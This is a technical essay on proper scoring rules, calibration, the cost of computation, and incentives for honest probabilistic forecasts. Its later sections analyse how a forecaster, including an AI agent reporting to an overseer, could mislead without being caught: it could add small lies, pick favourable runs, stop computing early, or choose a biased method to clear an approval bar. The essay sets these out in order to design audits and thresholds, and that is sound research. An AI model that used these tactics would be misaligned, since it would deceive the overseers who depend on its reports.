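Suppose a model allows only two hypotheses, that an event has a probability of 0.1 or of 0.9, and the event happens half the time. If the program gives each hypothesis half the weight, the average of their log losses is 1.20 per observation. The averaged forecast, 0.5, has a log loss of 0.69.

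This difference becomes important as data accumulate. If the event happens 510 times in 1,000, the data favour the 0.9 hypothesis by a factor of about e⁴⁴. The exact posterior and ordinary variational inference then both put nearly all their weight on that hypothesis and forecast 0.9. The predictive method, without a penalty for departing from the prior, gives the 0.9 hypothesis a weight of about 51% and forecasts 0.51.

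The error in the forecast of 0.9 comes from the model, and computing the posterior exactly would reproduce it. But the weights of 51% and 49% no longer express how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis, because the program set them to make the mixture predict well. A user who wants to know which hypothesis is true should not rely on these weights.

Lai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the predictive method converges to the best forecast its family can produce as data accumulate. In one of their examples, the model sets the standard deviation of observations around an unknown average to 1, but the true value is 2. The exact posterior concentrates on a single value for the average, so its forecasts keep a standard deviation of about 1, and its 95% intervals eventually contain only 67% of outcomes. The predictive method's distribution for the average keeps a standard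 deviation of √3, which gives forecasts the correct standard deviation of √(1 + 3) = 2.

They suggest that if a parameter stays uncertain despite plentiful data, the model may be wrong to treat it as the same for every observation. The developer can also add a penalty that pulls the result toward the prior or the exact posterior, and adjust its strength to get any compromise between pure prediction and ordinary Bayesian inference.

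When the model is correct, the method's distribution concentrates around the right parameter more slowly than the exact posterior does. The method is also harder to optimize, which limits its use in very large models. It needs many comparable observations to score, so it can't be applied directly to a single unrepeatable event.

In *Predictive variational inference for flexible regression models*, Kock, Sisson and colleagues (2026) applied an extended version of the method to 19,020 simulated telescope images to tell gamma rays from background particles. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. When the threshold let through 1% of the background, the ordinary Bayesian forecast detected 8% of the gamma rays and the predictive version detected 32%. When it let through 20%, the figures were 73% and 89%.

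Most of this gain probably comes from a more flexible forecaster, and Kock and colleagues give the same explanation. In the extended version, the distribution over hypotheses can change with the measurements, so the program effectively mixes several logistic regressions and uses different ones for different images. When a strong penalty pulled the average distribution toward the exact posterior, the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell back to 8%.

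### Proper scores disagree about the best compromise

A developer who trains on outcomes still has to choose a score. The true probability has the best expected value under every strictly proper score, but a restricted family may not contain it. The best available report can then depend on the score, as the ranking of the two imperfect forecasters did in the earlier example. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecaster can report only 0 or 0.1, then 0 has the better expected Brier score and 0.1 has the better expected log score.

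This reversal requires a report extremely close to zero. A report of 0.00001 would still get a better log score than one of 0.1. But the scores can also produce different rankings when no report is near 0 or 1, because they trade off errors between questions differently.

For example, suppose two equally common kinds of event have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.60, but the model's second probability must always be 0.5 higher than its first. The Brier score is best when the model reports 0.055 and 0.555, which splits the error equally. The log score is best when it reports about 0.015 and 0.515, which leaves nearly all of the error in the second probability.

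For a small error, the log score's expected penalty is about (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). An error when p is near 0.01 therefore counts about 24 times as much as an equal error when p is near 0.60. The Brier score weights both errors equally. A forecaster trained on one score may therefore look biased to someone who evaluates it with the other, even though its training worked as intended.

More data don't remove this disagreement. Deshpande and colleagues compared two models fitted to 100,000 points by maximum likelihood. One could get the average right but assumed the wrong shape for the noise, and the other had the right shape but a built-in error in its averages. On 395,000 new points, the second model had the lower log loss (1.389 against 1.420), but the first had the smaller typical error in its averages (1.000 against 1.025). Which model is better therefore depends on what the forecasts are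 for.

### When minimizing a proper score gives calibration

Developers often hope that training on a proper score will at least make a model calibrated. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, says that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it optimizes the log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) cites this claim and shows that a model trained on a proper score can be miscalibrated even if the optimization is perfect.

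In their counterexample, the event happens and doesn't happen equally often, and the input x is spread evenly between −1 and 3 when it happens and between −3 and 1 when it doesn't. The true probability is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The curve with the best log loss gives about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5, and about 0.90 at x = 1.5, where it is 1. Logistic regression could instead give 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse log loss.

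The effect of a biased approximation depends on whether someone could improve its forecasts by adjusting the reported numbers alone. If an event happens 70% of the time when a model reports 0.8, replacing 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues observe that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers a strictly proper loss. Their main theorem extends this to models that are only nearly calibrated and to adjustments simple enough for a neural network to learn.

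Let f be the model's report and y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The theorem uses functions η(f) that stay between −1 and 1 and are *1-Lipschitz*, meaning they never change faster than f itself. The second property rules out very different adjustments for reports of 0.700 and 0.701.

The *smooth calibration error* is the largest average value of (y − f)η(f) that any such function can produce. For a model that always reports 0.8 when the event happens 70% of the time, the best choice is η = −1 and the error is 0.1. The *post-processing gap* is the largest reduction in average Brier loss that anyone can achieve by replacing f with f + η(f), keeping the result between 0 and 1. The theorem links the two:

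(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The proof starts by expanding the new loss:

average of (y − f − η)² = average of (y − f)² − 2 × average of (y − f)η + average of η².

The last term can't be negative, and the average of (y − f)η can't exceed the smooth calibration error. The loss therefore falls by at most twice that error, which proves the right-hand inequality. The left-hand inequality follows from adjusting the reports by βη, where β is the smooth calibration error and η is the function that attains it. The middle term then lowers the loss by 2β² and the last term adds back at most β², so the loss falls by at least β².

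If no gradual adjustment can lower a model's Brier loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. This holds however far the model is from the true probabilities. So a gradual adjustment can always improve a badly calibrated model, and a developer with enough new outcomes can find it.

The log loss needs a different version, because its penalties grow without limit near 0 and 1. Suppose two equally common kinds of event have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and a model reports almost 0 for the first and almost 1 for the second. The model's smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but correcting the reports can lower the log loss by an arbitrarily large amount. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the adjustment to the log odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), and limit it to 4 in either direction. In that version, the smooth calibration error is at most the square root of half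 the gap.

Logistic regression fails the condition because its log odds must be a linear function of its inputs, so it can't make the adjustment its forecasts need. A decision tree can make the adjustment because it stores a separate probability at the end of each branch and can change any of them. A deep network can usually represent a gradual adjustment with a few more layers.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why many large networks are well calibrated. If a few more layers would noticeably reduce the loss, the developers or the training algorithm would probably have found the improvement already. Older image classifiers often trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, which left room for improvement on new data and made them poorly calibrated. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that training a network will satisfy its condition.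 Błasiok and colleagues do prove this for an idealized procedure that minimizes the sum of Brier loss and a penalty for complexity. If every gradual adjustment to the predictions would add at most 0.0001 to the penalty, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

### What calibration leaves wrong

Calibration averages over all the questions that get the same report. A model that reports a 0.3 chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, even though it gives rainy and dry days the same probability. The average error can also be small when the error on rare cases is large.

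Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecast matches the exact posterior. In the example with only two hypotheses, the exact posterior assigns a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens half the time, so a calibrated forecast has to differ from it.

When the model is right, calibration and fidelity no longer conflict, but adjusting the reports may still leave most of the approximation's error. In the earlier example of two correlated quantities, a forecaster using the usual factorized approximation reports about 5% for two different events: that the first quantity is above 0.71, and that the first exceeds the second by more than 1. The exact probabilities are 24% and 1.3%.

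If these two questions come up equally often, events reported at 5% will happen about 13% of the time. An adjustment based only on the reported number should change 5% to 13%. The forecaster is then calibrated on these questions, but its reports are still far from 24% and 1.3%. The average excess Brier loss falls from 0.018 to 0.013, so the adjustment removes only about 30% of the loss caused by the approximation. Removing the rest requires a correction that depends on the question as well as the reported number.

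## Will a forecaster pay for a more accurate computation?

Correcting an approximation question by question takes computing time, and a proper score may not make that worthwhile. Such a score gives a forecaster one incentive to report what it has computed and another to compute well. The first holds however small the stake, if the forecaster cares only about its score and computing time. The second depends on whether the stake is large enough to justify the computing time, and it weakens quickly as the answer improves.

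### How many draws a stake buys

Suppose a forecaster loses B times its Brier score, pays c for each independent draw, and reports the raw share of draws in which the event occurs. With m draws, sampling error and computing together cost it

Bp(1 − p)/m + cm.

This is lowest at

best m = √(Bp(1 − p)/c).

If the stake B is $100 (10,000 cents), the cost c of each draw is one cent and p is 0.5, the forecaster buys 50 draws. It spends 50 cents on them and expects to lose another 50 cents to sampling error. These two amounts are always equal at the best number of draws, m.

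With 50 draws, the report typically differs from p by about 0.07. Halving that error takes 200 draws, and the forecaster buys that many only if the stake is sixteen times as large, or $1,600. The larger stake also raises the forecaster's expected loss due to the event's own uncertainty from $25 to $400, and the sponsor may have to cover that loss to keep the forecaster taking part. If the sponsor could buy draws directly, the extra 150 would cost $1.50.

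The forecaster takes even fewer draws when the event is rare. With the $100 stake and p = 0.01, it takes about ten. There is a 90% chance that the event occurs in none of them, in which case the forecaster reports 0.

A forecaster with some background knowledge may not take any draws. Suppose it has the prior from the bridge example under which exact posteriors average 1%. Learning p exactly would then save it 0.98 cents on average, less than the price of one draw, so it does best by reporting 1% for every bridge. These reports are honest, but they don't distinguish a sound bridge from a dangerous one.

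The square-root formula also assumes that the forecaster knows p(1 − p) before it starts drawing, which it usually doesn't. If it treats all values of p as equally likely and corrects its share with Laplace's formula, it should plan on 39 draws for the $100 stake. If the stake is below 36 cents, it should make no draws and report 0.5.

The stake also limits how much a forecaster will pay to remove approximation bias. If a method's probabilities are off by 0.05, switching to an unbiased one saves 25 cents per question at the $100 stake. A forecaster that knows about the bias will still keep the old method if the new one costs more than that.

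The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a language model. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the variance between runs of GPT-5.1's forecasts was about 0.011. At that variance, averaging ten runs is the best choice only if the stake is about 9,000 times the cost of a run.

### Which score buys the most accuracy

Neyman presents joint work with George Noarov and Matthew Weinberg on an expert who must forecast tomorrow's flip of a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely at first. Today the expert may flip the coin any number of times, paying c per flip and deciding after each one whether to continue. Neyman compares this to ensemble weather forecasting, where each simulation is like a flip and takes computing time.

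After n flips, one more flip moves the expert's estimate q up or down by an amount with variance of about q(1 − q)/n². The expected reward G is a convex curve, so this movement raises its average height by half the variance times the curvature G″. The expert stops when the gain, q(1 − q)G″(q)/(2n²), falls below c. By then q is close to the true bias p, so

number of flips ≈ √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c)).

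For a Brier score with stake B, G″ is 2B, which gives the earlier formula again. So, at least when flips are cheap, an expert who learns p while flipping buys about as many flips as one who knew p from the start.

The log score has a curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)), so p cancels out of the formula for the number of flips. With a $50 stake on the log score and flips at one cent each, the answer is 50 flips whatever the value of p. With the $100 Brier stake, it is also 50 when p is 0.5 but only ten when p is 0.01. The approximation is rough when p is that small, but the log score clearly gives a forecaster more reason to study unlikely events.

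To compare scores fairly, Neyman puts them on one scale. An expert who never flips the coin gets 0, and one who knows every coin's bias exactly gets 1 on average. He then defines an *incentivization index*, which is the average over all biases x from 0 to 1 of

(x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(ℓ/4).

A higher ℓ means that the sponsor puts more weight on large errors, with ℓ = 1 for the absolute error and ℓ = 2 for the squared error. As the cost c of each flip approaches zero, the average of the error raised to the power ℓ approaches a constant times c^(ℓ/4) times the index, so a lower index means a more accurate expert.

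The table shows how close four scores come to the best possible one, which would have a value of 1:

| Score | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 4 | ℓ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-odds | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.962 |
| Log | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Brier | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| Spherical | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.984 |

The root-odds score gives a reward of −√((1 − x)/x), where x is now the probability the expert gave to what happened. It penalizes probabilities near zero even more harshly than the log score does. Such scores lead the expert to estimate heavily biased coins very precisely and balanced ones less precisely, which gives the lowest average error. The Brier and spherical scores do better when the sponsor mainly wants to avoid large misses.

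The differences are modest. For squared error, the typical miss under the Brier score is about 6% larger than under the best score, and raising the stake by 25% would make up the difference. But these figures give every coin equal weight. If most of the questions concern rare events, the choice of score matters more.

### Designs for other kinds of effort

Some computations are all or nothing, such as one long simulation that the forecaster either runs or skips. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the score that gives the strongest incentive to run such a computation when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. If the sponsor knows the forecaster's starting probability, the best curve G is a V with its point at that probability. For a starting probability of 0.5, this is the zero-one score, which pays 1 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome the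 higher probability and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the simulation will move the forecaster's probability from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6. Under the V-shaped score, its expected payment rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so it will spend up to 0.1 on the simulation. If the sponsor pays 1 minus the Brier loss, the expected payment rises only from 0.75 to 0.76.

For other starting probabilities, the V amounts to a choice between two bets with the same expected payment before the computation. With a 1% event, the forecaster can choose to receive 1 if the event happens or 1/99 if it doesn't. If the top payment is $100, learning p exactly in the bridge example is worth 37 cents to the forecaster under the V and less than one cent under the Brier score.

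Because the V is straight on both sides, it has the same weakness as the zero-one score. The reward depends only on which side a report falls, so a forecaster gains nothing by refining its estimate unless it might change sides. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper score restores a strict preference for the truth, though such a small amount gives the forecaster little reason to do more work. They also prove that the Brier score can be arbitrarily far from the best score for a known situation, but is within a constant factor of the best when the sponsor has to choose a score without knowing the starting probability.

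Their results for several questions are more surprising. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and one effort reveals each answer with probability 1/10. If the forecaster receives the average of ten V-shaped scores, the effort raises its expected score by 0.05. If the forecaster can instead choose afterward which single question counts, the effort raises its expected score by 0.33, because it has a 65% chance of learning at least one answer.

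Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, consider a sponsor who doesn't know what the forecaster can learn and wants the best worst-case guarantee. They limit the expected payment to an honest forecaster instead of each payment, which allows the log score. They find that the log score is best for repeated flips of a coin and the Brier score for a broader class of estimates that improve with more data.

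The curvature formula explains the difference. The gain from one more flip depends on p(1 − p)G″(p), which is the same for every coin under the log score. If the size of the next improvement doesn't depend on p, the gain is smallest where G″ is smallest. Under the Brier score, G″ is constant, so the gain is then the same for every p.

These designs assume that the forecaster doesn't mind risk. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) instead consider a forecaster whose risk aversion is known to the sponsor and doesn't change with wealth. When there are two outcomes, the best score again offers two bets that the forecaster values equally before computing. The bets' terms depend only on the starting probability and the degree of risk aversion.

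At a starting probability of 0.5, these are the same bets as before, paying 1 or nothing. But the computation may be worth less to a cautious forecaster. By Liu and Saona's formulas, a forecaster that would accept 0.17 in place of an even chance of 1 or nothing would spend at most 0.054 on the simulation that moves its probability to 0.4 or 0.6. A forecaster indifferent to risk would spend up to about twice as much. A developer could avoid this by building a forecaster that maximizes its expected payment.

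### When the reward changes the answer

Sometimes a sponsor doesn't want the forecaster to do more work. A pollster who asks voters how likely a project is to succeed wants to know what voters think, and a large reward for accuracy might lead them to research the question. Tsakas (2020), in *Robust scoring rules*, shows that the reward can in this way change the belief being measured. Voters still report truthfully, but they report beliefs they would not have held without the survey.

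Tsakas proves that, under a mild condition on the cost of gathering information, some scores reward the truth but make any research unprofitable. A sponsor can also shrink the rewards of any proper score until the reports are as close as desired to the forecaster's original beliefs. The forecaster that made no draws when the stake was below 36 cents is a simple example. An evaluator who wants to know what probabilities an AI system uses in ordinary work has the same reason to keep the stake low, because with a high stake the evaluator may instead measure what the system can do with extra effort.

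Costly computation also undermines the *revelation principle*, a standard reason for considering only truthful schemes. Under any payment scheme, people respond in the way that suits them best. The sponsor can replace that scheme with one that asks for their beliefs and then makes the best response for them. The payments are the same, so telling the truth is optimal, and the sponsor loses nothing by using a truthful scheme. Liu and Saona use this argument to limit their search to proper scores.

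The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study games in which each player chooses a program, and the computation it uses lowers the player's payoff. The revelation principle can fail in such games. For example, suppose a sponsor pays $1 for correctly saying whether an event is more likely than not, and a forecaster can find out with one second of computing. In the truthful version, the sponsor asks for the exact posterior and uses it to pick the side. If finding the exact posterior takes an hour, the forecaster will compute for a second and report any number on the correct side, because it gets the same payment and saves the rest of the hour.

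A strictly proper score would add some reward for the exact number, but perhaps not enough to justify the hour. Other familiar results also fail when computation reduces a player's payoff. Rock-paper-scissors normally has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. It has none if choosing at random takes more computation than always playing the same move, because each player then prefers a fixed move, and any fixed move can be beaten.

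### Paying for a correct calculation

A proper score can also buy the answer to a mathematical problem, as Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, discovered. Suppose a client has a long list of statements about a machine with 100 components, and wants to know how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of working and broken parts make all of them true. The client can't count them but can hire a *prover* with far more computing power:

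1. The prover reports a count, y.
2. The client picks one combination at random and checks whether it makes all the statements true, which is quick.
3. The client pays the prover by the Brier score, treating y/2¹⁰⁰ as a forecast of the result of that check.

The check succeeds with probability equal to the true count divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so the prover maximizes its expected payment only by reporting the exact count. The client never verifies the count and relies on the prover's self-interest. The method works for a class of counting problems that seem far too hard for the client to solve.

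But *Rational Proofs* treats the prover's computing as free. A count that is off by one reduces the expected payment by only about 10⁻⁶⁰ of the stake, so a prover that pays for its own computing would test a few random combinations or report 0 without testing any. If exactly one combination works, reporting 0 costs the prover almost nothing, though the client might badly need to know that the list isn't contradictory.

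In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) point out that a prover may get lazy and return a default answer when a wrong one reduces its payment so little. They measure this loss with a *utility gap* u, meaning that any wrong answer reduces the payment by at least 1/u. For the counting scheme, u would have to be around 10⁶⁰.

Some calculations allow a much larger penalty. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, by Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, describes a scheme for calculations made of simple steps arranged in layers. The prover gives the final answer and the two numbers that went into the last step. The client checks that step, picks one of the two numbers at random, and asks how the prover got it. The client repeats this until it reaches the original data.

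If the final answer is wrong and the last step checks out, at least one of the two numbers added in that step must also be wrong. The client follows a wrong number with probability at least 1/2 at each layer. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten layers, so the client catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/1,024. If the prover would lose $100 when caught, its expected loss from a wrong answer is about ten cents, and that can easily exceed the cost of the additions. However, Campanelli and colleagues show that for NP, a class of problems that includes satisfiability, no short proof of this kind can make wrong answers noticeably costly. They get around this by adding cryptography and assuming that the prover's computing power is limited.

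A prover with many clients has another reason to be careless. Campanelli and Gennaro (2015) observe in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* that quick wrong answers can earn more than slow correct ones, because they leave time for more problems. This effect can be strong in the coin-flipping model. Suppose a sponsor pays a forecaster for its improvement in Brier score over always answering 0.5, and the forecaster has time for 39 draws. On average, it earns 0.08 if it uses them all on one question, but 1.08 if it uses one on each of 39 questions. Campanelli and Gennaro propose a stricter definition that removes this incentive, and a scheme that meets that definition for some layered calculations.

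Data may cost a forecaster more than arithmetic. In *Computational principal-agent problems*, Azar and Micali assume that a client and the prover it hires both pay for each input they look at, that the prover pays less, and that calculating with known inputs is free. If the answer is a sum of separate contributions from the inputs, the client needs to look at only one input to score it. For example, suppose a laboratory reports the average of 1,000 measurements. The client repeats one measurement at random and charges the laboratory for the squared difference between the result and the reported average. The laboratory minimizes its expected charge by reporting the true average.

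But skipping one measurement hardly changes the average. If the measurements are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the laboratory will make the last one only if the stake is at least about 12 million times the cost of a measurement. For a product of all the inputs, Azar and Micali prove that no scheme with a single report works unless the client looks at every input itself. With two rounds of messages, the client can approximate the value of any continuous function as closely as it likes by looking at one input.

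### When the score is expensive to compute

Calculating the score may take too much computation for the client. Suppose two parties compete in 50 provinces, and a forecaster sends the client a program that returns the probability of any of the 2⁵⁰ possible election results. To calculate the Brier score, the client has to square all 2⁵⁰ probabilities and add them up. The log score requires only the probability of the actual result, but its penalties have no limit.

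In *The Query Complexity of Scoring Rules*, Azar and Micali (2012) prove that, without randomness, any strictly proper score with bounded payments must look up the probabilities of at least about a quarter of the possible results. If it looked up fewer, there would be three results such that, whenever one of them occurs, the score ignores the probabilities of the other two. For forecasts limited to those three, the score would depend only on the probability of what happened. By a classical theorem, such a score must be a version of the log score, which is unbounded.

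With randomness, two lookups are enough. The client looks up x, the probability of the actual result, and z, the probability of a result chosen at random, then pays 2x/2⁵⁰ − z² + 1. The average of z² over random choices is the sum of all the squared probabilities divided by 2⁵⁰, so the expected payment is a rescaled Brier score.

The rescaling also divides the incentive by 2⁵⁰. On average, even a perfect forecast earns at most 1/2⁵⁰ of a unit of payment more than one that gives every result the same probability. If the computing costs one cent, the unit would have to be at least 2⁵⁰ cents, or about 11 trillion dollars, for the forecaster to recover that cost.

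## Can a forecaster profit by hiding a false report behind approximation error?

A proper score gives a forecaster little reason to remove a small error or avoid a small lie, so a forecaster with an outside stake can gain by misreporting, whether its probabilities are exact or approximate. Approximation makes the lie harder to prove. It also lets the forecaster mislead without inventing a number, by choosing which run to report, which method to use or when to stop. Re-running the computation catches much of this, but it can't show whether the procedure itself is biased.

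### The price of a small lie

In the general form of the earlier outside-stake example, a forecaster believes p, loses B times its Brier score, and gains L for each unit of probability it reports. Its best report is the q that minimizes B(q − p)² − Lq, which is p + L/(2B), capped at 1. With B = 1 and L = 0.1, the forecaster adds 0.05 to its reports. This raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.0025 and brings in 0.005 from outside, for a net gain of 0.0025 per question. Raising B to 5 would reduce the exaggeration to 0.01.

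A reader who knows both stakes can undo this shift. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that under the Brier score a stake of this kind shifts every report by the same constant, so subtracting the constant recovers the belief. Under the log score the shift is about Lp(1 − p)/B, which is largest at even odds and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The problem is more serious when the reader doesn't know the stakes, or when the outside gain isn't linear in the report.

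This derivation doesn't depend on how the forecaster arrived at p, so a forecaster using exact inference would tell the same lie, but that lie may be easier to detect. If the model and data are open and the exact posterior is easy to compute, an auditor can calculate p and expose the lie from a single report. When nobody can compute p, the auditor has to look for other evidence.

### Telling a lie from an error

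One way to detect false reports is to compare forecasts with outcomes. Near even odds, the share of events that happen in n questions has a standard error of 0.5/√n. A shift of 0.05 in the reported probabilities is twice the standard error when n is 400, so an auditor needs about 400 resolved questions for a 50% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and about 785 for an 80% chance.

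Halving the size of a false report's error quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test based on outcomes can avoid this, except when reports are close to 0 or 1. A forecaster that reports 1 when the true probability is 0.95 is much easier to catch, because the report is refuted if the event fails to happen even once, and 59 questions give a 95% chance of at least one such failure.

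Over 400 questions, the forecaster in the example gains 400 × 0.0025 = 1, the same as B. A smaller lie earns more before the auditor can detect it. With a shift of 0.01, the forecaster gains only 0.0009 per question, but the auditor needs 10,000 outcomes, and by then the total gain is 9. A forecaster that is trying to avoid detection and can wait for its gains should therefore use a smaller shift over more questions.

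Even when the auditor finds a shift, its cause is unclear. An honest forecaster may use a method whose errors average 0.05 because a better one would take more computation than the improvement is worth. If the forecaster computed its probabilities exactly, approximation error couldn't explain the shift.

An auditor who can vary the stake has a better test, which is to ask the same question twice, once when a high report benefits the forecaster and once when it doesn't. Innocent bias affects both answers, so a consistent difference between them suggests a lie. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.07, as in the news-searching system described earlier, about 31 pairs of answers give an 80% chance of detecting a lie that shifts the report by 0.05, without waiting for any outcomes. This works only if the forecaster can't tell which stakes are real.

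### Choosing among genuine runs

The forecaster can also use noise to mislead without making up any numbers, by running its procedure several times and reporting the result it likes best.

Suppose the runs are centred on p with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the forecaster reports the higher of two runs. That report is on average 0.04 above p. If the errors are symmetric, its expected Brier score is the same as that of a single run, because the higher and lower runs have the same expected squared distance from p, which must therefore equal that of a single run. The forecaster's expected score is no worse than if it had honestly reported one run, but averaging the two runs would have improved it by about 0.0025.

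The highest of ten runs is on average 0.11 above p. Its expected excess Brier loss is 0.013, compared with 0.005 for a single run and 0.0005 for the average of all ten. With L = 0.1, the forecaster's preferred report is only 0.05 above the average, so it does better to choose a run near that value than the highest one. Among ten runs, it will typically find one within about 0.01 of its preferred report. If anyone asks for evidence, it can produce the complete record of a real computation.

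A single suspicious report is weak evidence of dishonesty, because about 6% of honest runs land at least 0.11 above the average. Stronger evidence comes from the runs the forecaster didn't report.

Lovén and colleagues tested selection by having a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answer 100 questions up to 32 times each. They took the typical probability of the tokens in an answer as its confidence. A program then selected one answer per question by its Brier score, sometimes adding a bonus if the confidence reached a threshold. With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus raised the selected answers' Brier loss by 41% compared with no bonus. On questions where the model was usually wrong or unreliable, 66% of the selected confidences fell just above a threshold of 0.7, compared with 19% when there was only one answer per question. Selecting answers at random produced no such effect.

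The selecting program knew the correct answers, so these effects may differ in size for a real forecaster, who wouldn't know them. But the distortion came entirely from the program's choice among the model's outputs, since the model had no stake and did not misreport anything.

### Choosing when to stop

A forecaster that counts draws can also inflate its report by choosing when to stop. Suppose p is 0.5 and the forecaster stops the first time more than half of its draws show the event. With a limit of 99 draws, the share it reports averages 0.78. This trick is crude, since half the time the forecaster stops after one draw and reports 1.

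Laplace's formula removes the bias on average across questions if the forecaster's prior is right. Each corrected report is the best estimate given the draws so far, regardless of why the forecaster stopped. But a forecaster can still profit from stopping early even if it corrects every report.

For example, suppose an overseer approves any plan whose reported chance of success is at least 0.6, and plans' true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the forecaster computed each chance exactly and reported it, the overseer would approve 40% of plans, and 80% of those would succeed. Suppose instead that the forecaster simulates each plan until its corrected estimate reaches 0.6, stopping after six draws if it never does. One success in one draw is enough, since the formula then gives 2/3. The overseer now approves 60% of plans, and only 66% of those succeed.

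None of these reports is false. Each is the probability the forecaster would bet on when it stops computing, which meets the earlier definition of honesty, and the reports are calibrated. The forecaster has misled the overseer only by choosing how much to compute. A proper score discourages stopping early, because more draws would improve the score, but when the stake on the score is small, the approvals may be worth more to the forecaster than that improvement.

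A forecaster can also hide a false report through its choice of method. In the earlier example of two correlated quantities, the usual variational method gave 1% to an event with an exact probability of 16%, and 5% to another with an exact probability of 1.3%. A forecaster that wants a low number for the first event and a high one for the second can use this method for both, and switch to sampling whenever the errors would hurt it. Each number is the output of a standard method, but a forecaster that knows which way the method errs is misreporting if it repeats the raw output.

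### What an audit can check

The obvious remedy is to make the forecaster commit to a method, a number of runs, a stopping rule and any correction before the question arrives. Someone else should then supply the random seed, because a forecaster that picks its own can try several in private.

Averaging also reduces how far a forecaster can shift the report by selecting among results. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.022, so the highest of ten such averages is only about 0.034 too high. Computing those ten averages takes 100 runs.

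An auditor can then re-run the computations behind a sample of reports. If the computation is exactly repeatable, any mismatch reveals a violation. No lie in the example gains more than 0.0025, so if the auditor checks a random 1% of reports, a penalty above 0.25 per mismatch makes every lie unprofitable. That penalty is a quarter of the Brier stake and costs far less than raising B enough to prevent the lie.

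The auditor often can't reproduce a language model's answers exactly, because they can depend on how a server batches requests, but can still compare reports with fresh runs. Suppose a forecaster should report a single run but adds 0.05 to it. Re-running 17 questions ten times each gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting this, while an auditor with only outcomes would need 785 resolved questions for the same chance. If the forecaster instead reports the highest of ten runs, the average gap between reports and fresh runs over four questions is about three times its standard error.

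These checks compare the report with the procedure's output, so they can't detect bias in the procedure itself. The variational method that returns 1% for a 16% event will also return 1% when the auditor runs it, so the forecaster will pass every check. A developer who benefits from low forecasts could have chosen that method for this reason, to build the misreport into the forecaster's design.

The auditor again needs outcomes to find such a bias, or problems small enough to solve exactly. Fixing the procedure makes outcomes more useful, because everyone who uses it adds to the same record. Small test problems are quicker, but a method that is accurate on them may fail on large ones. It is safer if someone with no stake in the answers chooses the procedure.

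### When a report decides whether a plan goes ahead

Under an approval rule, a forecaster's payoff from outside the score does not rise linearly with the probability it reports. Lovén and Tarkoma study an agent that reports its plan's chance of success to an overseer, who uses the report to decide whether the plan goes ahead. A proper score then penalizes the agent for inaccuracy, but the agent also values approval.

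Suppose the overseer wants to approve plans with at least a 40% chance of success. Let approval be worth V = 0.09 to the agent, with B = 1. If the overseer sets the approval threshold at 0.4, an agent whose plan has a 10% chance can raise its report by 0.3 to reach it. This lowers its expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, which equals V, so every plan with more than a 10% chance of success will be approved.

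The remedy in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* is to raise the bar by the largest lie worth telling:

bar = 0.4 + √(V/B) = 0.7.

An agent whose plan has a 40% chance of success is now only just willing to report 0.7. Agents with weaker plans report truthfully and accept rejection. Agents whose plans have between a 40% and 70% chance all report 0.7, and those with stronger plans report truthfully. The overseer approves exactly the plans it wanted to, although many of the reports are false.

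The same idea works for every strictly proper score if the overseer sets the bar where the score divergence between 0.4 and the bar equals V/B. The overseer doesn't need to know how common good plans are. The rule doesn't have to jump from rejection to approval, but it must be steep. In this example, the overseer will make some mistakes unless the probability of approval rises somewhere at a rate of at least 6.7 per unit of reported probability.

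Lovén and Tarkoma also prove that the conflict is unavoidable in this setting. If approval rises linearly with the report, all the agents exaggerate by the same amount under the Brier score, but the overseer can't cleanly separate good plans from bad. Any rule that separates them gives some agents a reason to lie, so the overseer causes the misreporting by choosing the best rule for its own decision.

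This remedy requires the overseer to know V/B, which for an AI system depends on its training. If V/B is really 0.16, a bar of 0.7 lets through every plan above 30%. If V/B exceeds 0.36, some agents with plans below 40% gain even by falsely reporting 1, so no bar works under the Brier score. The overseer can then make lying less valuable by approving only some reports of 1. If V/B is 0.72, approving half of them keeps out the plans below 40% but also rejects half of the good ones.

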